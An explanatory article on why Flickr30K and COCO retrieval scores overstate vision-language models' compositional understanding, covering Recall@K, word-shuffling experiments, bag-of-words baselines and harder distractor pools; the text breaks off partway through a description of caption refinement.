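# Why Flickr30K and COCO retrieval scores miss compositional failures in vision-language models

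## What do the Flickr30K and COCO retrieval tests ask of a model?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that processes both images and text. Many such models can judge how well an image and a sentence match, and image-text retrieval is the usual test of that ability. The test uses a pool of photographs with captions written by people, usually from Flickr30K or COCO (Common Objects in Context). The model ranks the images for a given caption (text-to-image retrieval) or the captions for a given image (image-to-text retrieval), and the score measures how often it finds a correct match.

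Scores on both tests have risen a lot since 2014, but some researchers dispute that a high score shows a model understands pictures and sentences. They argue that a model can find the right caption by coarse alignment, which means recognising the objects and setting while ignoring how they are arranged. Much of the dispute depends on details of the tests, starting with the captions.

### The photographs and their captions

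The idea of testing image description by ranking is slightly older than Flickr30K and COCO. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) objected to the common practice of grading captions that systems write themselves, because the grade reflects both whether the system has linked the sentence to the picture and whether it writes decent English. Having the system choose from a fixed pool of human captions tests only the first. Grading also becomes automatic, since the score is based on where the system ranks the original caption. The paper found that these scores ordered systems much as human judges did, although they underestimated the systems' actual performance.

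People who caption their own photographs leave out what is obvious from the picture. In a sample of 100 pictures from one large collection of Flickr photographs, 67 captions gave information that nobody could get from the image, such as the name of a person or place. So Hodosh and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five plain descriptions for each of 8,000 Flickr photographs. Flickr30K extends that set to 31,783 images and 158,915 captions, according to *From image descriptions to visual denotations* by Young, Lai and colleagues. The new pictures mostly show people in everyday activities.

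COCO is about four times larger, and its makers chose the pictures differently. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes how they searched Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories, together with various types of scene, to find pictures with several objects in a natural setting. Crowd workers again wrote five captions per image. They were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details and not give people proper names. They were not asked to distinguish the photograph from similar ones.

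Chen and colleagues estimated how likely someone writing captions this way is to use a given word when the thing it names is in the picture. The probability is high for nouns such as "elephant" and lower for verbs and adjectives. The captions are also short. Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Granularity and Model Robustness for Image-Text Retrieval*, counted 10.6 words and 0.76 adjectives in the average COCO caption, and 12.3 words and 1.14 adjectives in the average Flickr30K caption. Quantifiers (words of quantity) appear about once in eight captions in COCO and once in four in Flickr30K. Based on these counts, the paper describes both collections as coarse-grained. Many captions still state who is riding, holding or standing behind what, so a model could use this information about arrangement, but it may not need it to score well.

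Nearly all researchers test on the same portion of each collection. Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, set aside 1,000 Flickr30K images and 5,000 COCO images for testing, and researchers still call these divisions the Karpathy splits. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELIP*, report 5,000 captions for the Flickr30K test images and 25,010 for the COCO test images. On COCO, a caption query therefore has one right answer among 5,000 images, and an image query has about five among 25,010 captions.

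### How a dual encoder ranks the candidates

Most of the models in this debate are dual encoders, which turn the image and the text separately into one vector (a list of numbers) each and then compare the two vectors. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to tell real pairs from mismatched ones (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

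1. An image encoder converts the photograph into a vector, and a linear map carries that vector into a space that images and texts share.
2. A text encoder does the same for the caption. CLIP takes its output at a marker that closes the sentence, so a single vector has to stand for everything in the caption.
3. The program divides each vector by its own length, so that all vectors have length one.
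4. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. For vectors of length one, this dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.
5. It sorts the candidates by this score, highest first.

For an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $t$, before the division by length, the score is

$$s(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

If each vector had only two entries, an image at (0.6, 0.8) and a caption at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A caption at (1, 0) would score 0.6 with the same image, so it would rank lower. Real models use vectors with hundreds of entries and calculate the score the same way.

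The two encoders never exchange information, so the image vector is the same whether the caption describes a horse or a bus. Each image and caption therefore needs to be encoded only once, and the Flickr30K test takes 6,000 encodings and then five million dot products, which a computer handles quickly. Some other models process image and text jointly, which takes more computing time. Zhan and colleagues therefore rank the candidates with a fast first pass and apply the slower comparison only to those at the top.

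Only the order of the scores matters. A match that scores 0.24 ranks first if the highest-scoring distractor (a candidate that is not the match) scores 0.23, and no step checks whether a caption accurately describes an image.

### Recall@K

The standard measure is Recall@K, or R@K, the share of queries for which a labelled match is among the K highest-scored candidates. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, writes it as

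$$\text{R@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{rank}(y_i\mid x_i)\le K\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the query, $y_i$ its match, $N$ the number of queries, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In text-to-image retrieval $x_i$ is a caption and $y_i$ its one image. In image-to-text retrieval $x_i$ is an image with several captions, and the rank is that of whichever caption the model places highest. Papers usually report K = 1, 5 and 10.

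This made-up example shows the calculation for a pool of six images, with one caption each to keep the table readable. Each cell gives a cosine score, and the true pairs are in bold.

| Caption | Horse | Cyclist | Woman | Dogs | Market | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horse eats grass in a field | **0.31** | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| A man cycles past a shop | 0.13 | **0.29** | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
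| A woman with an umbrella waits to cross | 0.10 | 0.26 | **0.24** | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Two dogs run along a beach | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | **0.33** | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Everyone is enjoying the afternoon | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 | **0.15** | 0.17 |
| A cat sleeps on a bed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.11 | **0.32** |

Text-to-image retrieval ranks the images in each caption's row. Four captions rank their own image first. The umbrella caption ranks its image second, behind the cyclist, and the vague caption about the afternoon ranks its image last. R@1 is therefore 4/6, or 66.7%, and R@5 is 5/6, or 83.3%. Image-to-text retrieval uses the same scores but ranks the captions in each image's column. Five images rank their own caption first, and the market ranks its caption third, so R@1 is 83.3% and R@5 is 100%.

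Recall means little without the size of the candidate pool. A random ordering gets an R@5 of 83.3% with six images, but only 0.1% with the 5,000 COCO images. Karpathy and Fei-Fei's model had an image-to-text R@1 of 38.4% on 1,000 COCO images and 16.5% on all 5,000. The same model scored lower on the larger pool because more distractors could outscore the match.

Recall also depends on the labels. The scoring treats as wrong any image-caption pair that the dataset doesn't list, but *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) showed that some images also match captions not listed for them.

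On the real datasets, image-to-text retrieval is the easier direction because, as *Active Mining Sample Pair Semantics for Image-text Matching* (2023) points out, each image has five matching captions but each caption has only one matching image. Suppose the market picture had four more captions, all of which mention stalls and fruit. The image query would now probably succeed, because only one correct caption has to rank first, but the vague caption would still fail as a text query. The advantage comes from being able to miss odd or uninformative captions, not from better odds of guessing correctly. A random ordering has an R@1 of 0.1% in both directions, with five right answers among 5,000 captions or one among 1,000 images. For CLIP the gap is about 20 points on both datasets: Radford and colleagues report R@1 of 88.0% for image-to-text against 68.7% for text-to-image on Flickr30K, and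 58.4% against 37.8% on COCO. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) reports the same tendency in much smaller training runs.

### The zero-shot condition

CLIP reached those figures zero-shot, meaning without training on the training split of the dataset being tested. In computer vision, the term had usually meant recognising object categories absent from the training data, but Radford and colleagues widened it to cover whole datasets. They included retrieval as a sanity check because CLIP is trained to match images to texts, so failure at this on new data would cast doubt on the model.

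Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller dataset, and a model fine-tuned on a dataset can no longer be tested zero-shot on it. A model fine-tuned on COCO has not seen the test images, but it has trained on pictures from the same searches, with captions by workers who followed the same instructions, so its score partly reflects familiarity with COCO's subjects and caption style. Fine-tuning can raise scores substantially. In the CLIP paper's comparison, an earlier model called Unicoder-VL rose from 64.3% to 86.2% in image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K after fine-tuning. On COCO, the best fine-tuned system in the comparison scored 73.5%, about 15 points above zero-shot CLIP. A model trained on one dataset can still be tested zero-shot on another. *CLIP-Lite* (2021) describes a model trained on COCO captions, so it treats only the model's Flickr30K result as zero-shot.

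The two tests became standard for CLIP and its successors for fairly clear reasons. Retrieval uses only the score a dual encoder already computes, whereas other tasks may need extra parts or training. The splits are public and have stayed fixed since 2014, so a new model's results can be compared with a decade of older ones. The zero-shot rule also lets groups with very different training data compare results. *Vision-Free Retrieval* (2025) still uses both datasets as its standard zero-shot tests, and Zhan and colleagues use them to evaluate add-ons for CLIP and for SigLIP, a later dual encoder.

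Zero-shot evaluation rules out familiarity with the dataset as an explanation for a high score, but it doesn't test whether the model used the whole sentence or only its nouns.

### Compositional understanding, and the argument

Compositional understanding is sensitivity to how the parts of a scene or sentence combine, including which attribute belongs to which object, who does what to whom, and how many there are. Researchers usually test it with pairs of captions, one true of the image and one altered. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) provides several of the standard examples.

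- **Word order:** "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". The words are identical, and only their order settles who eats.
- **Attributes:** "the black jacket and the blue sky" against "the blue jacket and the black sky". Both colours and both objects remain, but the colours have changed owners.
- **Relations:** "the dog is behind the tree" against "the tree is behind the dog".
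- **Counting:** "two dogs run along a beach" against "three dogs run along a beach".

These overlap, since English uses word order to mark both attributes and relations. Counting is somewhat different. A model with bag-of-words behaviour, which scores a caption by its words regardless of their order, cannot tell the horse captions apart, but it can detect the change from "two" to "three". To choose correctly, it must also match the number word to the number of dogs in the picture. Radford and colleagues listed counting objects in synthetic scenes among the tasks at which zero-shot CLIP was weak. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) still lists number, along with colours, actions and relationships, as something to alter in its prompt for generating wrong captions.

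Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that retrieval scores should not be read as evidence of compositional understanding.

1. A model can reach high recall by coarse alignment alone, so long as few distractors show the same objects and setting as the match in a different arrangement.
2. The Flickr30K and COCO test pools contain few such near copies.
3. High recall on these pools therefore does not show compositional understanding.

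If we replace the first caption in the invented pool with "grass eats a horse in a field", a bag-of-words model still gives it a score of 0.31 with the horse picture. That picture still ranks first because no other image contains a horse, grass or a field, so ignoring word order doesn't lower the model's retrieval score. To expose the error, the pool would need a second image with the same contents arranged differently, so that the model would have to use the arrangement to choose between them.

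High recall doesn't show whether a model can handle composition, but it also doesn't imply that the model usually fails at it. A model that always identifies correctly who eats what would also rank the horse picture first, and would get the same score as a model that doesn't. Measuring how often real models fail requires a different kind of test.

Both premises are empirical and could be false. We can check the second by looking at what the pools contain. The first is vague because it doesn't specify what counts as a "high" score. Coarse alignment might be enough for a model to reach 60% but not to get close to 90%. There is also some evidence that word order matters for retrieval. Hodosh and colleagues found in 2013 that their systems did better when the text features captured word order, and Hendriksen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it was a critical factor for the four dual encoders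 they tested, contrary to earlier assumptions. Neither finding refutes the first premise as stated, since a model may lose some recall without word order and still score high. An experiment can measure how much it loses.

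## Can a model score well when the word order is destroyed?

The most direct way to find out how much retrieval depends on word order is to remove the order and rerun the test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in 2022 with four vision-language models: CLIP, BLIP, X-VLM and Flava. They shuffled the words of every caption in the Flickr30K and COCO test sets, left the images and labels alone, and calculated recall as usual. In a second version, they kept the captions intact and cut up the images instead.

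When the words in every caption were shuffled, BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 90.2% of the Flickr30K images. Recall fell, but it should have collapsed if the models needed to know who does what to whom to find the right picture. The paper concludes that a model can do well at retrieval without using order or composition. How far that conclusion holds depends on how much recall fell and why.

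### How they rearranged the captions and images

The experiment used five shuffles of differing severity. This is what they do to one caption:

| What moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair |
| Nouns and adjectives | green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene |
| Everything except nouns and adjectives | remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair |
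| Trigrams (runs of three words) | a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind |
| Words within each trigram | scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair |
| All words | chair a with blue remarkable behind green scene ball a |

The last row is a made-up example, because the paper illustrates the full shuffle with a different caption. The other rows come from the paper.

Shuffling the nouns and adjectives produces a sentence that reads normally but attaches the colours to the wrong objects. Shuffling all the other words keeps the ball blue and the chair green and changes only how they relate. Moving whole trigrams keeps most neighbouring words together, so "a blue ball" stays intact. Only the full shuffle removes nearly all the word order.

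The milder shuffles sometimes leave the caption unchanged. When *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) rebuilt the four shuffles from the original code for another test, this happened with a shuffle in 18% of items. The losses from the milder shuffles are therefore probably a little smaller than they would be if every caption had changed.

For the images, Yuksekgonul and colleagues cut each photograph into four rows, four columns or nine equal patches and shuffled the pieces. They ran each type of shuffle three times with different random seeds. The standard deviations were mostly below one percentage point and never much above two, so the losses don't depend on one particular shuffle.

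The CLIP model was ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, so its scores on intact captions are lower than those Radford and colleagues reported. BLIP and X-VLM were fine-tuned on the dataset they were tested on, so their scores are not zero-shot.

### How much recall the models lost

Each cell gives R@1 in percent, first for image-to-text and then for text-to-image retrieval.

| Model and dataset | Intact | Nouns and adjectives shuffled | All words shuffled | Nine image patches shuffled |
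|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 50.3 / 30.1 | 42.0 / 24.4 | 34.1 / 20.5 | 28.4 / 20.9 |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4 / 63.5 | 71.0 / 51.3 | 69.0 / 50.5 | 59.4 / 48.8 |
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 78.4 / 59.1 | 69.0 / 50.1 | 58.7 / 42.3 | 55.9 / 41.1 |
| BLIP, Flickr30K | 97.2 / 86.9 | 91.9 / 78.6 | 90.2 / 77.0 | 87.5 / 73.9 |

Across the four models, both datasets and both retrieval directions, the full shuffle lowers R@1 by between 7% and 33% of its original value. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses of most models as "marginal". The word is fair for BLIP on Flickr30K, which loses 7% of its image-to-text R@1, but hard to defend for CLIP on COCO, which loses about a third of its R@1 in both directions.

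When the word order is destroyed, BLIP fails to rank a correct caption first for 9.8% of Flickr30K images, 3.5 times the original 2.8%. R@5 does not reflect most of these failures, falling only from 99.9% to 98.8%.

Under the four milder shuffles, CLIP's image-to-text R@1 on COCO stays between 40.4% and 42.0%. This is a relative drop of 17% to 20%, a little over half the drop from the full shuffle.

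For the argument about retrieval scores, though, the recall that remains without word order matters more than the recall that is lost. Ranking the COCO captions at random would give an R@1 of about 0.02%, while CLIP reaches 34.1% with no usable word order. BLIP with every word shuffled also outscores CLIP with intact captions, on both datasets and in both retrieval directions. An image-to-text R@1 of 69% on COCO doesn't by itself show whether the model was given intact captions or shuffled words.

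A model can score at least 90% on Flickr30K image-to-text retrieval without word order. On COCO, with fully shuffled captions, none of the four models scored above 69.0% on image-to-text retrieval or above 50.5% on text-to-image retrieval. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model could reach 80% on COCO without word order.

An unordered caption still includes the colours, verbs and number words, which is more than coarse alignment requires. A reader can often work out the original order from the words alone. For example, "horse", "grass" and "eating" have only one plausible arrangement. The experiment therefore tests the role of word order in particular, and a model that used only the objects and setting might do worse.

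*ICSVR* (2023) gives some idea of which words matter, though for retrieving videos rather than photographs. It deleted different kinds of words from the captions and tested 12 models. On the MSRVTT dataset, CLIP4Clip's text-to-video R@1 fell from 43.4% with intact captions to 37.0% without verbs, and to 9.7% without nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Swapping the objects within a caption had only a small effect, but replacing them with unrelated objects was about as damaging as deleting them.

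### The shuffled images

Rearranging the image's nine patches usually lowers scores more than shuffling the words. CLIP loses 44% of its image-to-text R@1 on COCO, X-VLM falls from 79.1% to 46.3%, and Flava falls from 45.4% to 18.2%, a loss of 60%. These losses are too large to call "marginal". Shuffling strips of the image lowers scores less. CLIP still scores 40.2% with shuffled rows and 41.0% with shuffled columns.

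These results are harder to interpret than the caption results because cutting up a photograph damages the objects as well as their arrangement. A border between patches may separate a horse's head from its body, and a model may then fail because it can't recognise the horse, not because it missed a relation. A small rider on a small horse may also fit inside a single patch, which leaves their relation intact. The paper describes the method as more severe than shuffling captions, and says it was used because moving individual objects around in a photograph is difficult. The results show that a model can often match a picture to its caption when the picture's large-scale layout is gone, but they don't show how much of the drop in score comes from losing the layout.

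### A replication with other models

In 2025 Hendriksen and colleagues repeated the five caption shuffles on four dual encoders (CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT) without fine-tuning them. For text-to-image retrieval, they reported the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10, which can be at most 300.

| Model | COCO, intact | COCO, all words shuffled | Flickr30K, intact | Flickr30K, all words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
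| ALIGN | 116.1 | 85.8 | 162.0 | 120.4 |
| AltCLIP | 115.2 | 88.4 | 155.2 | 121.6 |
| GroupViT | 52.8 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| CLIP | 91.3 | 41.2 | 108.3 | 69.2 |

ALIGN and AltCLIP lose 22% to 26%, and GroupViT loses 21% on COCO and 11% on Flickr30K. CLIP loses 36% on Flickr30K. Its COCO result is probably unreliable, because three of the milder shuffles reduce the sum to around 30, well below the 41.2 for the full shuffle, and no other model shows a similar pattern. CLIP's scores on intact captions are also unusually low, with a text-to-image R@1 on COCO of 16.2%, compared with 30.1% in the 2022 experiment.

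Hendriksen and colleagues say their findings contradict the 2022 paper, which they describe as showing that reshuffling words does not affect retrieval. But that paper reported clear losses, and most of the new ones fall within the same range. The papers disagree mainly about how to describe a loss of roughly a quarter, and the results fit both descriptions. The 2022 paper emphasises that most of the score survives, while Hendriksen and colleagues emphasise that reshuffling affected the score more than any other change they tried.

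### Why recall falls

The results could mean that most queries can be answered without word order, or that the models don't use it. The first could be true without the second, and high recall doesn't imply that a model fails at composition either.

The text vectors of the models tested must depend on word order in some way, because all the models in both experiments lost recall when the words were shuffled. Shuffling would not change the recall of a strict bag-of-words model. The loss doesn't show that the models use order correctly, since a vector can change when the words move without encoding who did what to whom.

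Recall can also fall because jumbled captions are unfamiliar input. The text encoders learned mostly from ordinary phrases, so a jumbled caption might produce a poor vector whether or not the query needs word order to find the right image.

Hendriksen and colleagues tested both shuffled captions and captions with typing errors, such as "omtorcycles" for "motorcycles", which leave the word order intact. For ALIGN on COCO, typos reduce summed recall by 11%, not much less than the 14% reduction from shuffling nouns and adjectives. For GroupViT on Flickr30K, typos do as much harm as shuffling all the words. The comparison is imperfect because a typo may also make a word unrecognisable.

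Reversing a caption also makes it strange, but in principle it preserves the order information, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. In *ICSVR*, shuffling lowered R@1 on MSRVTT by 6.3% on average, and reversing lowered it by 9.1%. On a second dataset, the losses were 5.5% and 5%, respectively. If lost information were the main problem, reversal should have been much less harmful than shuffling. But a model that reads from left to right might take a reversed "horse eats grass" to mean that the grass eats the horse, so reversal could also hurt a model that uses order.

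Outside retrieval, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) measured how closely the representations of vision models and language models correspond. In the vision-to-language mapping, scrambling the COCO captions weakened the correspondence more than deleting every word except the nouns. The paper takes this as a sign that word order matters, but the scrambled captions still contain all the nouns, so the strangeness of the text seems at least as good an explanation.

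The noun-and-adjective shuffle is evidence that some models do use word order. Its output can read like a normal sentence, as in the example above, but the meaning is wrong. For BLIP on COCO, it lowers image-to-text R@1 by 10.4 points, compared with 12.4 for the full shuffle. For X-VLM the losses are 13.6 and 15.8 points, and for Flava they are about equal. Strange grammar can't easily explain most of the loss in these models, which seem to respond to which noun or adjective stands where. For CLIP, the noun-and-adjective shuffle causes only about half the loss of the full shuffle, so unfamiliar text may play a larger part.

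The experiment can't separate these causes, but its main conclusion holds either way. To the extent that shuffling lowers scores because the captions are unfamiliar, the shuffled score underestimates what a model could achieve from the words alone, and the queries need word order even less than the drop in scores suggests. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the models don't need word order for most of the queries they answer correctly, but not the stronger claim that they ignore it.

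### Training a model on unordered words

A better control would be a model trained only on unordered words. It cannot use word order, and unordered captions are familiar to it, so its recall directly measures how well a model can retrieve using the words alone.

Burns, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Language Features Matter*, trained something close to this before CLIP existed. One of their text encoders simply averages the vectors of the words in the caption and passes the result through further layers:

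$$t=g\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word, $n$ the number of words and $g$ the further layers. A sum is the same in any order, so "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" get identical vectors. They compared it with an LSTM, a network that reads the words one after another and can therefore use their order.

The order-blind averaging encoder usually matched or beat the LSTM. With fine-tuned FastText word vectors, its image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K was 59.4%, compared with 52.1% for the LSTM. Its text-to-image R@1 was 42.6%, compared with 39.0%. On a pool of 1,000 COCO images, it was ahead by about one point in each direction.

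The LSTM did win in some cases. On Flickr30K image-to-text retrieval, it scored 45.2% against 23.3% when the word vectors started from random values. It also won there with Word2Vec, another set of pretrained vectors, if these stayed fixed during training. Burns and colleagues suspected that the LSTM generally did worse because it overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training captions. If so, a better sequence model might have gained something from word order. The result still shows that a model with no access to word order can reach about 60% on Flickr30K, but not whether such a model could reach the 97.2% that BLIP gets with intact captions.

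In *A Fistful of Words*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained two CLIP-style dual encoders on about three million image-caption pairs, one with intact captions and the other mostly with bags of words. They then tested both models on COCO retrieval.

| COCO R@1 | Trained on intact captions | Trained mostly on bags of words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, image-to-text | 23.0 | 17.7 |
| Zero-shot, text-to-image | 19.0 | 13.7 |
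| Fine-tuned, image-to-text | 55.8 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuned, text-to-image | 38.9 | 37.7 |

The zero-shot model trained on bags of words loses roughly a quarter of its R@1, but its training captions had lost most of their words as well as their order. For nine captions in ten, Tejankar and colleagues shuffled the words, deleted function words, rare words and the 1,000 most frequent words, and kept at most four of the rest. The average caption shrank from 10.3 words to 3.2, and a fifth of the pairs dropped out because no words remained. Some of the loss in R@1 is probably due to the shorter captions rather than the missing word order.

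The small gap after fine-tuning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning gave the model another chance to learn from COCO captions. The control is imperfect too, because one caption in ten stayed intact and the text encoders started from language models already trained on ordinary sentences.

Tejankar and colleagues also trained a model after shuffling the words in every caption without deleting any, which is much closer to the right comparison. They reported its accuracy only on ImageNet, a test of naming the main object in a photograph, where it scored 26.9% against 29.5% for a model trained on intact captions. The equivalent retrieval experiment would train one model on intact captions and another on the same captions shuffled, and test each on the kind of captions it was trained on. The difference in recall would measure how much word order contributes to recall on these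 datasets.

One result suggests that sensitivity to word order adds little to retrieval scores. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO to reject reordered captions, its retrieval scores were no better than after ordinary fine-tuning on COCO.

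## Why do the other images in the pool rarely expose a compositional error?

Misreading a caption lowers R@1 only if the pool contains an image that fits the misreading and doesn't differ from the correct image in some easier way. Suppose a model takes "a man in a brown coat leads a white horse" to mean a white coat and a brown horse. A photograph of a man in a white coat leading a brown horse would expose the mistake. If he were leading a cow instead, the model could rule out the photograph by the animal alone, so it wouldn't test whether the model had matched each colour to the right object.

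Yuksekgonul and colleagues expect such distractors to be rare because people who build large caption datasets try to cover many subjects and settings rather than collect images with similarly worded captions. The paper doesn't count such images in the test pools, but we can work out how much the count would matter.

### How little a bag-of-words model would lose

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose a model ignores arrangement completely but makes no other mistakes. For a share $q$ of the captions, the pool contains exactly one distractor with the same contents as the match in a different arrangement. For all other captions it contains none. The model cannot tell the match from the rearranged distractor, so it ranks the wrong one first half the time. The match then comes second, which still counts as a success at R@5:

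$$\text{R@1}=1-\frac{q}{2},\qquad \text{R@5}=1.$$

| Share of captions with a rearranged distractor | R@1 | R@5 | Accuracy on a two-caption test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

With $q$ at 2%, about 500 of the 25,010 COCO captions have a rearranged distractor, and the model fails on about 250 of them, which lowers R@1 by one point. The last column gives the same model's accuracy at choosing between two captions for one image, where the captions differ only in arrangement and the model can only guess. The results differ so much because every item in the two-caption test depends on arrangement, compared with one in fifty in the retrieval test.

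A real model seldom gives two images exactly the same score. But if arrangement doesn't affect the scores, other small differences between the images will make the wrong one score higher about half the time. Models also make many other mistakes, so a one-point loss would be hard to notice, let alone trace to its cause.

Several rearranged distractors per caption would lower the scores more. With $m$ of them, the match is equally likely to take any of the first $m+1$ places, so R@1 falls by $qm/(m+1)$. R@5 doesn't fall until $m$ reaches five. If every caption had nine rearranged distractors, the model would score 10% at R@1 and 50% at R@5. Some papers nevertheless rely on the more lenient R@5. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) uses it in both directions to test its models on Flickr30K and COCO.

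### What the closest distractors look like

The real value of $q$ depends partly on which scenes occur in the world. Nobody has photographed grass eating a horse, so no pool of any size will contain that distractor. A distractor with swapped colours is more likely, since both blue and black jackets exist.

In *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*, Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) worried that the usual pools might be too small to contain many meaningful distractors. They searched the roughly 5,000 captions of 1,000 Flickr30K images for sentences in which two people or groups could trade places, such as "a man holding a child". After excluding cases where the swap would keep the meaning ("a man talking with a woman") or might break the grammar, they had 296 pairs. That is about 6% of the number of captions, which gives a rough idea of how often captions can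 be rearranged. For one of these pairs to matter in retrieval, the pool would also need a photograph of the reversed scene, and few photographs show a child holding a man.

The same paper compared these swapped captions with ordinary captions of other Flickr30K images. Each item consisted of one image, its correct caption and one distractor, and the model had to pick the correct caption.

| Distractor | Bag-of-words model | LSTM trained on Flickr30K |
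|---|---|---|
| Caption of another image with the same main person noun | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Caption of another image with the same scene noun | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| Correct caption with the two people swapped | 50.0% | 52.0% |

The first two rows are more informative than the last, where the bag-of-words model can only guess. A caption that shares its main noun with the correct one is a fairly close distractor by the standards of a random pool, but this model rejected about nine in ten of them without using word order. It did slightly better than the LSTM, which reads the words in order. Hodosh and Hockenmaier suspected that a model could solve much of the usual ranking task by recognising what beaches, streets and offices look like. The setting rules out many of the events that a caption might describe, such as swimming in an office.

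More recent examples from COCO look similar. In *DINORANKCLIP* (2026), CLIP returned a cat on a toilet for a caption about a cat in a sink, and a runway with no field for "a small blue plane sitting on top of a field". The paper's own model corrected 42 of 50 cases in which CLIP ranked the wrong image first but had the match in its top ten, using details such as texture, object size or foreground colour. These are real mistakes about details, but a model could correct the first two with the words "sink" and "field" alone. The examples were chosen to show what the new model does well, so we can't use them to estimate how many of CLIP's errors involve arrangement.

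### Filling the pool with similar images

If the distractors are too different from the match, one remedy is to add more similar ones. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Cross-modal Image-text Retrieval* (Chen, Yao and Jin, 2023) did this after noting that the best models were close to the maximum score at R@10. X-VLM, for example, scored 98.2% for image-to-text and 90.5% for text-to-image retrieval on COCO.

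They began with a pilot, drawing 100 image-caption pairs at random from the COCO test set and having X-VLM find each caption's image among those 100. Then they gave each caption its own pool, with the matching image and 99 images similar to it. X-VLM's recall dropped sharply, although the number of candidates was the same. For "a woman with glasses and a scarf skateboards down the sidewalk", a random pool might contain no other skateboarder, while in a pool of similar images the model has to look for the glasses and the scarf.

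They then built larger versions of both tests, called MSCOCO-FG and Flickr30K-FG, where FG stands for "fine-grained".

1. They combined the original test images with 120,000 unlabelled photographs from COCO. None of these overlapped with the usual training images.
2. They used CLIP to turn all the images and test captions into vectors.
3. For each test image, they selected the nine images closest to it, judged by similarity both to the image itself and to its captions.
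4. They merged these sets and removed duplicates.

Adding unlabelled photographs enlarged the COCO pool from 5,000 to 31,244 images and the Flickr30K pool from 1,000 to 6,867. All five models tested did worse at text-to-image retrieval on the new pools, called MSCOCO-FG and Flickr30K-FG. X-VLM, the best of them, had an R@1 of 44.5% on MSCOCO-FG and 78.7% on Flickr30K-FG. Image-to-text retrieval stayed much easier, with X-VLM at 84.2% on MSCOCO-FG. The extra photographs had no captions, so they added distractors only when the query was a caption.

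A larger pool lowers recall whatever it contains, so as a control, Chen, Yao and Jin also enlarged the original pools to the same size with random images from the same source. They tested X-VLM and an older model, VSE++, and R@5 was much lower with similar images than with random ones. Similar distractors therefore make retrieval harder beyond the effect of their number, which supports the claim that the standard pools are easy because they are sparse.

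The control doesn't show which ability the models lacked. Similar images can differ in many ways, including the objects they contain, and the selection process did not look for images with the same contents in a new arrangement. It also used CLIP to measure similarity. If CLIP is largely insensitive to arrangement, the selected images may include some rearranged scenes by accident, but they will also leave out images that another model would confuse. Chen, Yao and Jin acknowledge that relying on particular models may have biased the selection. CLIP was not among the five models they tested, so the low scores are not simply the result of testing a model on images chosen because that same model confuses them.

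*NaturalBench* (2024) relies even more on models to choose its examples. It searches Flickr30K for pairs of images and captions that OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 both match wrongly. This finds hard cases efficiently, but the two models' error rates on the resulting test don't measure how often they fail on ordinary images. Chen, Yao and Jin selected images that were similar to the matching image, whether or not a model had failed on them, so their test is less affected by this problem.

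The added images weren't checked against the existing captions. A caption such as "a giraffe stands in a field" is true of many pictures, so some of the errors recorded on the larger pool will be correct matches that the dataset doesn't list.

### Adding detail to the captions

In the second half of the project, Chen, Yao and Jin made such vague captions more specific in four steps.

1. **Finding the coarse captions.** They had CLIP rank the images for each caption. If the right image didn't come first, they treated the caption as coarse. This applied to more than half of all captions.
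2. **Generating details.** They gave a captioning model, VinVL, the image and the old caption, followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "It is", "The color of" or "The woman wears". VinVL completed the sentence. They discarded the result if its CLIPScore, a measure of fit that CLIP computes, was lower than that of the old caption.
3. **Merging.** The language model GPT-2 turned the two sentences into one. They filtered by CLIPScore again and kept the highest-scoring version.
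4. **Correcting.** About 40% of a sample of 100 new captions had minor errors, so 20 college students checked the captions against the images and fixed them.

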